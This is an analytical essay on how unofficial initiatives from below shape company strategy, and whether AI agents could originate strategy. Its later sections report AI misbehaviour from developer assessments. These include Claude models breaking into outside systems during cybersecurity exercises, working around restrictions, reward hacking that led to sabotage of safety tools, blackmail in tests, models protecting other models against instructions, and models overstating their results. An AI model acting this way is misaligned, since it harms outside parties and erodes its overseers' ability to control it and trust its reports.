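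In 1984 the management scholar Richard Pascale published a very different account, based on interviews with six Honda executives responsible for the American venture. They remembered arriving in Los Angeles in 1959 with little money and hardly any strategy beyond seeing what they could sell. They expected most from their larger motorcycles, but Americans rode these farther and faster than the Japanese did, and the machines began to leak oil and their clutches failed. The team had been running errands on Honda's little 50cc Super Cubs, which attracted attention, including a call from a buyer at Sears. The executives had worried that such small machines would hurt Honda's image among serious motorcyclists, but they sold them anyway because the larger ones were breaking down.

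Pascale's version has become the textbook example of emergent strategy. It gives much more detail about what happened in Los Angeles, but it relies on what successful people remembered more than 20 years later, and people like telling stories about luck and persistence. Michael Goold, who had worked on the Boston report, later defended it by saying that it was meant to help British manufacturers decide what to do next, so it hardly mattered how Honda had stumbled on its approach.

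The two accounts are more compatible than the argument suggests, because Pascale's explains why Honda led with small motorcycles in America, while the consultants' explains why Honda could make them so cheaply. The Super Cub is also a doubtful example of an autonomous initiative. It made up about a quarter of the team's opening stock, so selling it was already part of the plan. The team shifted its emphasis to the Super Cub under pressure, and the shift turned out to be very valuable.

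### How far the cases support the theory

The cases look less alike once one asks who began each change and what top management contributed.

| Change | Who began it | Top management's part |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's first microprocessor | An engineer, after a customer's order | Noyce encouraged it early |
| Intel's shift of capacity out of DRAMs | Managers applying an official margin rule | Ratified the exit in 1985 |
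| Nokia's purchase of Televa | A unit in the electronics division, after a government threat | Kairamo negotiated it |
| Digital phone research at Hermia | Managers at Nokia Mobile Phones | Kairamo's Volvo project helped to pay for it |
| Honda's small motorcycles in America | The local team, after larger ones failed | Had approved them as part of the range |

Only Hermia and the first microprocessor come close to Burgelman's pattern, and both had support from the top, though Kairamo thought the money that went to Hermia was for something else. The cases better support a weaker claim, that people below the top often built what the firm later turned to, and that top managers who changed direction were choosing among existing businesses. Burgelman took a similarly moderate view in 2015, when he wrote that radical changes sometimes start in the autonomous process and sometimes outside the company,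 and that often both happen at once.

Even the weaker claim comes from cases that researchers studied because the firms had succeeded. In 1993 the Stanford University News Service reported Burgelman's suggestion that initiatives from below might explain why some companies thrive while others perish. It gave Intel as an example of a company that thrived, and Sears and IBM as examples of companies in trouble. But testing this would require knowing how many autonomous initiatives Sears and IBM had, and they may have had plenty.

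The problem affects the theory's main prediction too. In *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation*, the 1991 paper on Intel, Burgelman proposed that experiments in the autonomous process are likely to come before a successful reorientation. That prediction could be correct even if experimenting made no difference. Suppose 10 of 100 firms reorient successfully, and nine of those 10 had experimented beforehand, but so had 81 of the other 90. The success rate would be one in 10 both for firms that experimented and for firms that didn't. Studies of successful firms leave out the other 90, so they can't show whether experimenting made a difference.

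Hindsight distorts the accounts in a second way. Grove and Moore's conversation is famous because Grove retold it after Intel had recovered, and he called leaving DRAMs Intel's best business decision only "in retrospect." Burgelman also began studying Intel after the exit, so he had to reconstruct the events of 1983 and 1984. He wasn't wholly independent of Intel's leaders either, since Grove wrote the foreword to *Strategy Is Destiny*. In Burgelman's favor, his account gives middle managers credit that Grove could have claimed, which one wouldn't expect from a flattering history.

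Failed initiatives are the hardest to study because they leave few records. Burgelman's original research on new ventures covered failing ones as well as successes, and he compares autonomous initiatives to mutations, most of which do not survive. But neither his work nor any other research discussed here gives a success rate. The closest figure is Mirabeau's count of five lasting projects out of seven, and a project can last two years without redirecting a firm. The share of autonomous initiatives that change a whole company's direction is presumably very small, but nobody knows whether it is one in 20 or one in 2,000.

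A long study of a single firm avoids some of these problems because it includes the uneventful years as well as the turning points. In *Strategy dynamics*, Thietart (2016) followed a large multinational for 42 years, combining qualitative interpretation with statistical analysis, and found that managers' choices explained part of what the firm did and when. But the part of its strategy that wasn't random was largely emergent and driven by the firm's own past.

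This counts against the idea that top managers freely choose a firm's direction, but it doesn't show that lower-level champions choose it instead. A strategy can emerge from old investments, habits and commitments without anyone starting something new. If the past matters that much, it also limits autonomous initiatives. Burgelman accepts this when he says that they are hard to predict but not random, because they grow out of what the firm can already do. Intel's microprocessors used its existing chipmaking skills, and Hermia's engineers worked for a company that already sold phones.

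## Why do people start unofficial initiatives, and do AI agents have similar reasons?

People tend to start unofficial initiatives when they know something that top management doesn't, can get time or money, and care enough about an idea to take a risk for it. AI agents can have the knowledge and the money. But they have no careers, and so far they have mostly persisted with tasks that someone gave them rather than ideas of their own.

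### What moves people

The people who answer a company's calls and run its laboratories learn things that its senior managers never hear about. For example, the manager behind the trilingual call center saw a demand that a director had dismissed. *How Resource-deprived Mavericks Circumvent Central Control* (Pedersen and Andersen, 2021) describes a wider gap at a market-leading telecommunications company facing fierce competition, where employees at the edges of the firm knew things from daily experience that decision-makers at the center did not.

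The usual view is that people need delegated power and slack, management researchers' term for spare time and money, to pursue opportunities unofficially. The company that Pedersen and Andersen studied had little of either, because competition had reduced the slack and top management had tightened its control. Most initiatives came from the top, but some entrepreneurial employees deliberately got around the formal rules to build new ventures. Pedersen and Andersen conclude that central control can provoke this kind of rule-breaking.

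This surprising result comes from one firm, and it doesn't show that scarcity produces more initiatives. With more slack, the same employees might have started just as many without having to break any rules.

Paola Criscuolo, Ammon Salter and Anne ter Wal studied a quieter version of this behavior in *Going Underground* (2014). They use "bootlegging" to mean research that people do without their employer's formal support. They found that people who did more of it tended to produce more innovations, especially in units where colleagues did it too. The benefit disappeared when the firm was making its research process more formal. The study measured how well individuals innovated, not whether their hidden projects changed what the firm did.

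Bootleggers work without permission, but some people carry on after a manager has told them to stop. Mainemelis (2010) calls this creative deviance in *Stealing Fire* and gives five examples. A designer at Pontiac ignored three orders to stop building a sports car prototype. An engineer at Hewlett-Packard kept working on a display after David Packard said to abandon it. A scientist at Nichia repeatedly defied the chief executive to develop bright LED lighting. The other two examples are a 3M engineer's machine for slitting tape and the film *The Godfather*.

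Mainemelis argues that firms cause many of their employees' unofficial initiatives. He draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that people break rules more often when a society teaches them to want something and then denies many of them the legitimate means of getting it. In a firm, employees can have ideas without permission, but they need materials, budgets and working time to develop them. Suppose a firm can pay to develop ten ideas a year, and a campaign for creativity raises the number of proposals from 20 to 50. Managers must now turn down 40 people instead of ten, and the campaign has made all of them more eager to continue.

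Freedom at work also makes disobedience more likely. People with more freedom can get the firm's resources more easily and worry less about punishment. They also have time to become attached to an idea. The attachment grows with the effort they put in, so an order to stop is harder to accept after six months than after a week.

A successful initiative can advance an employee's career, but starting one can also put their job at risk, as when the 3M engineer's manager threatened dismissal. Mainemelis points out that disobedience shifts the risk of failure from the firm to the employee. If the idea works, the firm gets a new product cheaply, and if it fails, the firm can blame the employee for ignoring an order. This may be one reason why firms that value creativity punish creative deviance inconsistently.

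Most people don't disobey. Mainemelis cites a laboratory experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger in which people tended to follow orders that were obviously flawed. In Wärtsilä's company magazine article *How innovation and creativity increase business productivity*, Mainemelis says that not all creative deviants are natural rule breakers, and that the setting can matter as well as personality.

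*Stealing Fire* is a theoretical paper with no sample, and all five of its examples succeeded. Mainemelis accepts that creative deviance can waste resources and produce nothing, but the examples don't show how often this happens. There may be dozens of scientists who defied a chief executive and wasted the budget for each one who started an industry.

Disobedience is also different from autonomous strategic behavior. The filmmaker behind *The Godfather* defied Paramount over the plot, cast, budget and location, but making a film was still part of Paramount's existing business. The manager who started the trilingual call center took the support unit in a new direction without breaking an order. Developers have reported many cases in which AI agents broke rules, but these are not necessarily cases of autonomous strategic behavior.

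### What an AI agent has instead

An AI agent starts work with a task prompt, a budget, a set of permissions and often a memory file. It also has habits from its training. Each of these can substitute for something that leads a person to start an unofficial initiative, but usually only in part.

An agent may know more than any manager about the firm's dealings with customers and suppliers. If it answers every customer's email, it sees all the complaints and odd requests, whereas a human employee sees a fraction of them. But a model normally doesn't change as it works, so what it learned on Monday is available on Tuesday only if the agent or someone else wrote it down. An agent whose memory file holds only suppliers' prices won't notice that 50 customers have asked for something the shop doesn't sell. What an agent can notice therefore depends on what its designers thought worth recording,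 and they usually have the existing business in mind.

Agents also have a different kind of slack from employees. Employers pay for people's time by the hour or month and can't watch all of it, and employees keep thinking about work after they finish a task. An agent usually runs when a person or a schedule starts it and stops when the task is done. Its slack is whatever its budget and permissions allow beyond what the task needs. This can be a lot, for example when an agent that can spend $5,000 has only $1,000 of stock to order, but it isn't idle time in which a new idea might come up.

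Some firms let staff spend 15 percent of their hours on projects they choose, and an owner could similarly let an agent use a share of its computing on projects it chooses. An initiative that began this way could still count as autonomous, because the owner would have asked for ideas in general and not for that specific one.

Bootlegging also depends on managers not looking. Software can record everything an agent does, but someone still has to read the records. Breunig (2026), a software developer, observes in the essay *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that models now produce more work than their users could ever review. An unofficial project could go unnoticed in those records even if the agent did nothing to hide it.

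Agents have no salaries, promotions or jobs to lose, so they risk less by starting an initiative, but they also have one less reason to persist with it. The manager who wanted to merge two databases kept arguing for the merger for most of two years after the first refusal. An agent has no comparable reason to raise a rejected idea again unless its instructions or notes mention it.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a career incentive is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which developers score a model's attempts at tasks and strengthen whatever led to high scores. Developers do most of this training before they deploy the agent. The scores can therefore explain the agent's habits, but the agent doesn't normally get a reward for a successful new business.

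Agents can be very persistent, which looks a bit like a champion's attachment to an idea. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found that the models tended to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm, which it calls recklessness. But the models were persisting with an exercise someone had set them, whereas a human champion often persists with an idea that the organization has already turned down.

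As for readiness to disobey, developers train models to follow instructions, which can make them too eager to act on what users write. When Breunig ran machine-learning experiments with Claude, an offhand remark or a question meant for later would lead it to change many settings on the next run without saying so. Claude was reading too much into the user's words rather than disobeying. Breunig largely fixed the problem with written instructions on scientific method, such as changing one thing at a time. This is one user's experience, though Breunig saw similar behavior in models from other developers.

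Breunig also warns that users must specify anything that isn't a model's default choice. An agent that fills gaps with common choices seems unlikely to invent an unusual business, but it might still depart from a firm's strategy by making an unusual firm more ordinary. For example, an agent running a shop that sells only left-handed tools might begin to stock right-handed ones because most tool shops do.

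### Do AI agents form goals of their own?

The argument that present AI systems form no goals of their own begins with how they operate. An agent starts when someone gives it an instruction, takes its goal from that instruction, and stops when it judges the goal met. This cycle doesn't require a goal that lasts from one task to the next. Employees, by contrast, bring their own ambitions to work and keep them after the workday ends.

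Anthropic's September assessment somewhat supports this view. Although the models behaved badly, they never left the exercises to pursue something else. In some cases they tried to stop, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. If Claude had other goals, one might expect them to have appeared in those runs, since it had gotten past the usual boundaries and had hours to act.

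This evidence is limited, though. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the finding covers four incidents. It searched about 481 million transcripts for others, but it began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That is a sensible way to find break-ins, but an agent that quietly started an unofficial side project within its owner's systems would not have stood out. An exercise in finding one hidden piece of data also leaves much less room for other goals than a business does.

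People who doubt the argument can reply that a goal, especially a broad one, leads to other goals. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for that hidden piece of data and decided it needed an account on a public software site. To get the account it needed an email address, and to get the email address it needed a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. Nobody had told it to raise money. When it couldn't find any, it found a free email service and continued the exercise.

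Each of these subgoals served the next, and Claude dropped the search for money as soon as it found another way to get an email address. Subgoals like these are not a strategy. On this evidence, an agent can invent many intermediate steps without inventing a final goal.

But people who start unofficial initiatives don't need ultimate goals of their own either. The director who started Supportability wanted more reliable products and cheaper support, which any telecommunications company wants. The project would have been autonomous whatever the director's private ambitions were. An agent could also start an autonomous project to pursue a goal that it got entirely from its owner.

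Suppose the owner of a bookshop approves a plan to sell new books and tells the agent running the shop that the wider aim is a steady profit. The agent notices that customers keep offering to sell it their old books, so it starts buying them and opens a second-hand section. This would meet every part of the test for autonomous strategic behavior, even though the agent wanted only what the owner wanted. So an agent can originate strategy without having independent goals. It matters more whether the agent treats the plan as a limit or as one possible way to reach the aim, and that depends heavily on its training.

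Training can also leave a model with dispositions that nobody specified. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators at other AI organizations, 2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. For example, suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, asking its user for permission in half of the attempts and going ahead without asking in the other half. It succeeds in 30 of the 50 attempts where it asks and 40 of the 50 where it doesn't. Training that strengthens whatever led to success will then favor not asking, even though nobody decided to discourage asking.

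Experiments have produced much stranger dispositions. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model that Anthropic trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this. Anthropic's title for the research, published in November 2025, attributes the behavior to reward hacking, or earning high scores by cheating.

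Ordinary text can have similar effects. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail in tests to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way.

These findings show that developers don't fully choose how their models behave. They are weaker evidence that an agent would start a new line of business, because an agent can have a disposition without starting an initiative. A slight tendency to agree to customers' requests could turn a specialist shop into a general store over thousands of small decisions, but no one would have originated that change, as with the pricing software's discounter.

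Determining why an agent acted as it did in a given case is difficult. Breunig notes that a model will nearly always apologize if its user seems angry, even when it made a good choice. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September the company regretted basing such a strong claim on what Claude had said it believed.

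Researchers can restart a model from a chosen point, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently, which they can't do with a manager. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and found that stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. So the model's stated belief explained less than it seemed to. Nobody can test in the same way whether the director would have started Supportability in 1999 if the product had worked properly. Studies of agents' motives could one day be more reliable than studies of people's, which depend on interviews and memory.

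### When agents exceed their instructions

Agents do things nobody asked them to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude went too far on real websites and systems. In most of them, it worked around a restriction to finish an assigned task. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

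A more serious case occurred when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well Mythos 5 could find and exploit security flaws. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, which affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

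An agent that gets around a restriction to finish its task is still pursuing its assigned goal, but by means it wasn't permitted to use. The deviant employees Mainemelis describes also pursued a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. But they were defending their own ideas, which their managers had rejected, whereas Claude was usually trying to complete the task it had been given.

A firm's "ends" must include the business set out in its official strategy as well as what it hopes to gain. For the bookshop, selling new books is a means of making a profit, but it is also the business set out in the strategy. Buying second-hand books therefore departs from the shop's ends, but getting past a website's access limit to check the price of a new book does not.

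In some tests, models seem to depart from their assigned goals. Anthropic's case studies from summer 2026 describe models that pursued motivations of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model, shaping an evaluation or steering a human coworker. The case studies follow earlier tests that put models in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. These cases show that such departures are possible, but not how often they happen in ordinary work, and protecting another model is very different from finding a new market.

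Sorting human and AI cases by both means and ends gives four groups.

| | Permitted means | Forbidden means |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned end** | Lab Consolidation; an AI agent's routine work | *The Godfather*; Claude working around website restrictions |
| **End outside the assignment** | The trilingual call center | Nokia's managers spending car-electronics money on phone research; a model protecting another model against instructions |

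The only kind of initiative without an AI example is one where an agent pursues a goal outside its assigned work and has permission to do so. This may still happen without being reported, because developers write incident reports about misbehavior, and an agent that used its own budget to try something new and harmless would not cause an incident. Businesses run by AI agents are a better place to look for an example.

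On the evidence so far, loosening an agent's restrictions would mostly lead it to finish its assigned tasks by riskier methods, rather than to start new things. An owner who wants it to start new things seems more likely to succeed by giving it a broader goal, time to explore and a small budget for experiments, none of which requires letting it break rules.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reports a different kind of exception in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). The researchers noticed in transcripts of standard tests that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions would affect future models. It would reason, for example, that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehavior and make it more common later. The tests did not mention training or future models, and nobody had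 tried to provoke such reasoning.

This goes beyond working around a restriction, because the model weighed consequences outside the task. An originator has to do that too, since a new business may take years to pay off. Apollo worries that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals.

There are good reasons not to read too much into this reasoning. It was occasional, and it affected the model's behavior in a test but didn't commit money or anyone's time to a project. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it came from reinforcement learning, during which models develop a habit of reasoning at length about how someone will test and reward them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has seen elaborate reasoning of this kind in its own models by the end of capabilities-focused training. GLM-5.3 also seemed to be protecting goals it thought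 its developers wanted, which is closer to defending an official strategy than to starting a new one.

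## Can AI models devise new strategies when asked?

AI models can write business plans that experienced investors rate at least as highly as those written by entrepreneurs, and some are better than managers at predicting which ventures will raise the most money. It is less clear whether they can devise a kind of business that nobody has tried. In all the experiments below, someone gave the model a task, so the results don't show whether an agent would start anything unasked.

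### Four levels of strategic reasoning

Devising a strategy can mean several tasks, some much harder than others. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranks them on a "causal ladder" by how far the strategist must reason beyond what anyone has observed. The paper adapts the ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished noticing patterns, judging the effects of actions, and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

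| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if things go on as they are? | Adjusting stock or hiring to a sales forecast |
| 2. Intervention | What happens if we take this familiar action? | Finding out whether coupons make people buy, or mostly go to people who would have bought anyway |
| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we tried something that has worked elsewhere? | Apple designing its own laptop chips after doing so for phones |
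| 4. New model | What kind of business would make this outcome possible? | Sam Walton building Walmart around a new answer to a supply problem |

Csaszar, Lee and colleagues think AI is already powerful at prediction and can help at every level. But they say framing new problems, and composing the theories that solve them, "remains a distinctly human activity." They give particular weight to human judgment here because a business that doesn't exist yet has no data, and getting that data requires an expensive launch.

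The lack of data on a new strategy is a good reason to expect the work to be hard, but people face the same problem. Walton had no data on Walmart when he started it. The essay also allows that AI might reach good strategies by search or optimization, without reasoning as people do. It uses a separate "delegation ladder" to describe how much authority firms will give to AI.

Most of the autonomous initiatives described so far don't need a new model of the business. When a manager set up the trilingual call center, other companies already answered calls in several languages, and a bookshop that starts buying second-hand books is copying thousands of others. Both are extrapolations that fall outside one organization's official strategy. Ted Hoff's general-purpose chip is a better candidate for the top level. So even if AI never reached that level, it could still devise initiatives like most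 of those in the telecommunications company's support unit.

Extrapolation depends on finding good analogies, and models and people seem to make opposite mistakes when looking for them. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues describe a study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that compared people with eight language models at matching business problems to analogous cases. People often overlooked valid analogies but seldom used a wrong one. The models rarely missed a valid analogy but offered many that were coherent and wrong. A firm using a model this way would get plenty of candidate analogies but would need a reliable way to reject most of them.

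### Can a model trained on the past have a contrarian idea?

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make the best-developed case that AI cannot do the most original strategic work. A language model learns from past text which words tend to occur together, so in their view it treats the most frequent claims in that text as true. But new knowledge often begins with a belief that the existing evidence doesn't support, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. Such a belief gives people a reason to run experiments and produce new evidence, a reason they wouldn't have if they believed only what the data already showed.

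They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Nearly all of its texts on astronomy would put the Earth at the center of the universe, so it would call Galileo deluded. It would be more likely to endorse astrology, which had eminent supporters.

Their longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin also thought heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in the attempt in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. A careful observer going by this evidence should have given up on powered flight. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1899 of being "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible," and went on to work with his brother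 on lift, propulsion and steering.

Someone who champions an unofficial initiative is in a similar position on a smaller scale, since the firm's figures don't yet support the new business. But many inventors believed just as firmly in flying machines that never flew. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose a convenient example, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time. Their argument shows that progress sometimes needs contrarian beliefs, but it doesn't show that people are good at choosing them. They also accept that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

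Several strategy scholars discussed the argument in Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate*. Felipe Csaszar replied that people also learn only from past experience. He added that AI doesn't need to think like a person to get results, just as airplanes don't flap their wings, and that it could generate and evaluate millions of possible businesses. Karim Lakhani argued that most innovation recombines existing knowledge. He said that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research and failure.

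Felin objects that the recombination argument doesn't explain how to choose which combinations to try. The number of possible combinations is astronomical and most are useless, so something has to make a particular one seem worth trying. Felin argues that people have theories that do this, while models have only statistics about what has gone together before. This is a problem for brute-force search, but less clearly one for a model that writes down its own theory and uses it to narrow the search, because the outcome then depends on how good the theory is.

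Felin also cites a real version of the 1633 thought experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, each only on texts from before a cutoff date, the earliest being 1913. Felin says that such models can only restate the dominant beliefs of their time, but gives no test results. The name suggests that the models have about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which would make them far too small to show what large models can do.

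The thought experiment also leaves out what an AI agent can do after training. The model of 1633 only answers questions, whereas an agent that runs a bookshop can buy 20 used books and see whether they sell. Felin and Holweg are right that the agent would need a reason to try this rather than something else, but customers who keep offering their old books would give it a reason that was never in the training data.

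### Plans written on request

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) reported the first careful experiment on AI-written strategies, now quite old, in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*. They obtained 309 applications to a European startup accelerator, a program that gives new companies money and advice, and randomly picked ten complete plans in English, five that the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each applicant's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan, including the product, the market and how to reach customers.

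They then recruited 250 people with investment experience to rate the ten plans. Each rater saw either the entrepreneur's version or the model's, chosen at random and unlabeled. The researchers had corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar. The model's plans scored slightly higher, by 0.14 standard deviations, and raters recommended accepting about 62% of them, compared with 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans. The difference in scores came entirely from the five rejected applications, since the two versions of the five accepted ones scored about the same.

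It's impressive that such an early model did this well, but the entrepreneurs had already done an important part of the work. In Burgelman's terms, they had found the need, and the model only had to link a product to it. Nobody launched the businesses, so the ratings show only how promising the plans looked to investors.

A larger trial, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), tested whether AI helps managers devise a strategy. Camuffo and colleagues built a system called Aristotle, which divides strategic thinking among ten AI assistants with separate jobs, such as defining the problem or checking a theory's logic. In December 2024 they tested a reduced version with three assistants in a trial of 976 managers recruited online. Each manager had to plan a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years.

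Every manager first wrote a plan alone. The researchers then randomly assigned each manager to revise it without help, with ordinary GPT-4o in a chat window, or with Aristotle, which ran on the same model. Two experts rated all 1,952 plans on a five-point scale without knowing how each had been produced.

| Group | Change in expert rating with GPT-4o | Change in expert rating with Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
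| All 976 managers | +0.26 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| 184 managers with at least ten years' experience | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.42 |
| 113 managers with PhDs | +0.55 (weak evidence) | +0.16 (not significant) |

*Changes are relative to managers who revised without AI.*

On average, the plain chatbot helped a little, but the purpose-built system didn't. Managers with PhDs who used Aristotle raised their own estimate of success by about eight percentage points more than those without AI, but the experts saw no clear improvement in their plans. Many of these managers asked the system only one question.

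Camuffo and colleagues emphasize that Aristotle improved experienced managers' plans "without confidence inflation." But they also report that these managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, so they presumably mean that better plans justified the increase. The improvement in plans only just reached statistical significance, and in one of several subgroups, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial also used a cut-down system, a simple problem and a model that is now far out of date. It is better evidence of how people use AI advice than of how well AI could strategize alone.

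### Judging other people's ideas

A firm needs to recognize promising initiatives as well as produce them, and the evidence that AI can judge ideas is stronger than the evidence that it can produce them. In a second study, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a business school's startup competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the judges, venture capitalists and other investors (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The model agreed with the judges most about a plan's finances and least about its innovativeness, the quality that matters most here. We can't tell whether the model or the judges were right, because the study only compared their opinions.

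A model's answers can vary when it is used as a judge. Camuffo and colleagues summarize *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell, Mirzayev and Vanneste, 2025) as finding that single AI evaluations could be erratic and biased, but many evaluations together were reliable. The Aristotle trial gives some support for this. Its researchers ran two models ten times each on every plan, and the average scores correlated at 0.74 with the experts' ratings of the managers' first drafts.

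*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) is the best test so far, and it used real outcomes from 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about the results. Each model predicted which project in every pair would raise more, and saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects without access to technology.

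The human rankings had correlations with the actual results of between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the strongest human forecaster. Combining models with each other or with people did no better than the best model alone. The models were from 2025, so the gap may well be wider now.

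But a good ranking can miss the one venture that matters, which would make it useless to someone looking for a new main business. Thirty projects make 435 pairs, and each project appears in only 29 of them. A forecaster who ranked the most successful project last and ordered the rest correctly would still get 406 pairs right, or 93%.

In Chatterji and colleagues, Felin describes evidence of this problem. A 2025 study by Bonelli found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools tended to back startups that resembled past successes. They got better at predicting ordinary outcomes, but were less likely to invest in the unusual companies that became rare, enormous successes. These tools were not necessarily language models, and investors who adopt them may differ from other investors in other ways. Still, an initiative outside the official strategy is likely to look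 unusual compared with the firm's past, so a firm that used AI to screen initiatives could reject the most valuable ones.

### Many copies, similar ideas

In Burgelman's theory, a firm can select only from initiatives that people have started, so those initiatives need to vary. A firm that replaces 100 managers with 100 copies of one model might get better ideas on average but fewer different ones.

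In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared ideas from students in a product design course with ideas from GPT-4 for new products that college students could buy for under $50. Potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product. The model's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. Customers found the model's ideas only slightly less novel than the students', but the model's ideas were much more similar to one another. The researchers also reanalyzed data from three other studies of AI and creativity and found less variety among the AI's ideas in all three.

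This hardly matters for a company that wants one good product now, because most of the top-ranked ideas were the model's anyway. It matters more for a company that may have to change direction for unforeseeable reasons, because today's customers can't say which idea will be valuable then. Suppose each idea has a 1% chance of being the business the company will need. With 100 unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one is right is 63%. If 100 copies of a model produce only ten different ideas between them, the chance is about 10%.

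Newer models produce more varied ideas, although Terwiesch and colleagues found that they still fell short of people. Several remedies brought the variety close to human levels:

- combining ideas from different companies' models
- asking a model to reason in steps before answering
- giving it randomly chosen personas or design constraints
- having it solve needs that people had identified

Generating more ideas also helped. As the number of ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the model covered more of the range of possible products and nearly matched people's coverage, but it still had trouble coming up with some kinds of product that students had thought of.

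These measurements probably overstate the problem for agents at work. The copies in an experiment get much the same prompt, while agents in a firm would deal with different customers, suppliers and breakdowns. Two copies of the same model would hear different complaints if one answered calls from Quebec and the other from Mexico. This is similar to giving the model random constraints or other people's unmet needs, both of which worked. The students may also be a demanding comparison, since managers who have spent years in one company may think more alike than a class does.

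Variety among judges may also be useful. In the same debate, Felin cites a study by Gius that found disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a startup's success. Copies of one model judging a firm's initiatives may agree too much to provide that signal. Averaging their scores makes AI judgments more reliable, but it would also remove any remaining disagreement.

### New proofs and familiar research ideas

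In March 2026 it was still reasonable to doubt that language models could come up with anything radically new. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman expressed this doubt in Chatterji et al., noting that common training methods keep a model fairly close to the text it first learned from. Felin and Holweg made a stronger claim in 2024, that a language model can't generate new knowledge or solve new problems.

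A mathematical result has since refuted the stronger claim. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. The model therefore wasn't repeating the most common view in its training data.

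AI models have done much worse at inventing research methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, asked two models to devise a way of training AI as good as a recent human method that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. In November, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which compared six recent models on its own staff's work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

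The obvious explanation is that mathematicians can check a proof quickly. OpenAI released its proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. A model can make thousands of wrong attempts at a proof and lose only computing time, and developers can use the same checks to train it. In Chatterji and colleagues, Csaszar applies this argument to strategy. A chess program learns from winning and losing, but strategy has no comparable signal, so he wants researchers to build tests that supply one. At present, the test of a new business is whether it makes money, which can take years to find out.

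Quick checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Epoch AI's first task the models could also try a training method and measure how well it worked. Each trial was slower and more expensive than checking a proof, which may explain part of the gap. The kind of feedback could also matter. A flawed proof fails, so a model has to keep looking, whereas a small tweak to a familiar training method may produce a small gain that looks like progress. A model that tends to rely on its first attempt would stop there.

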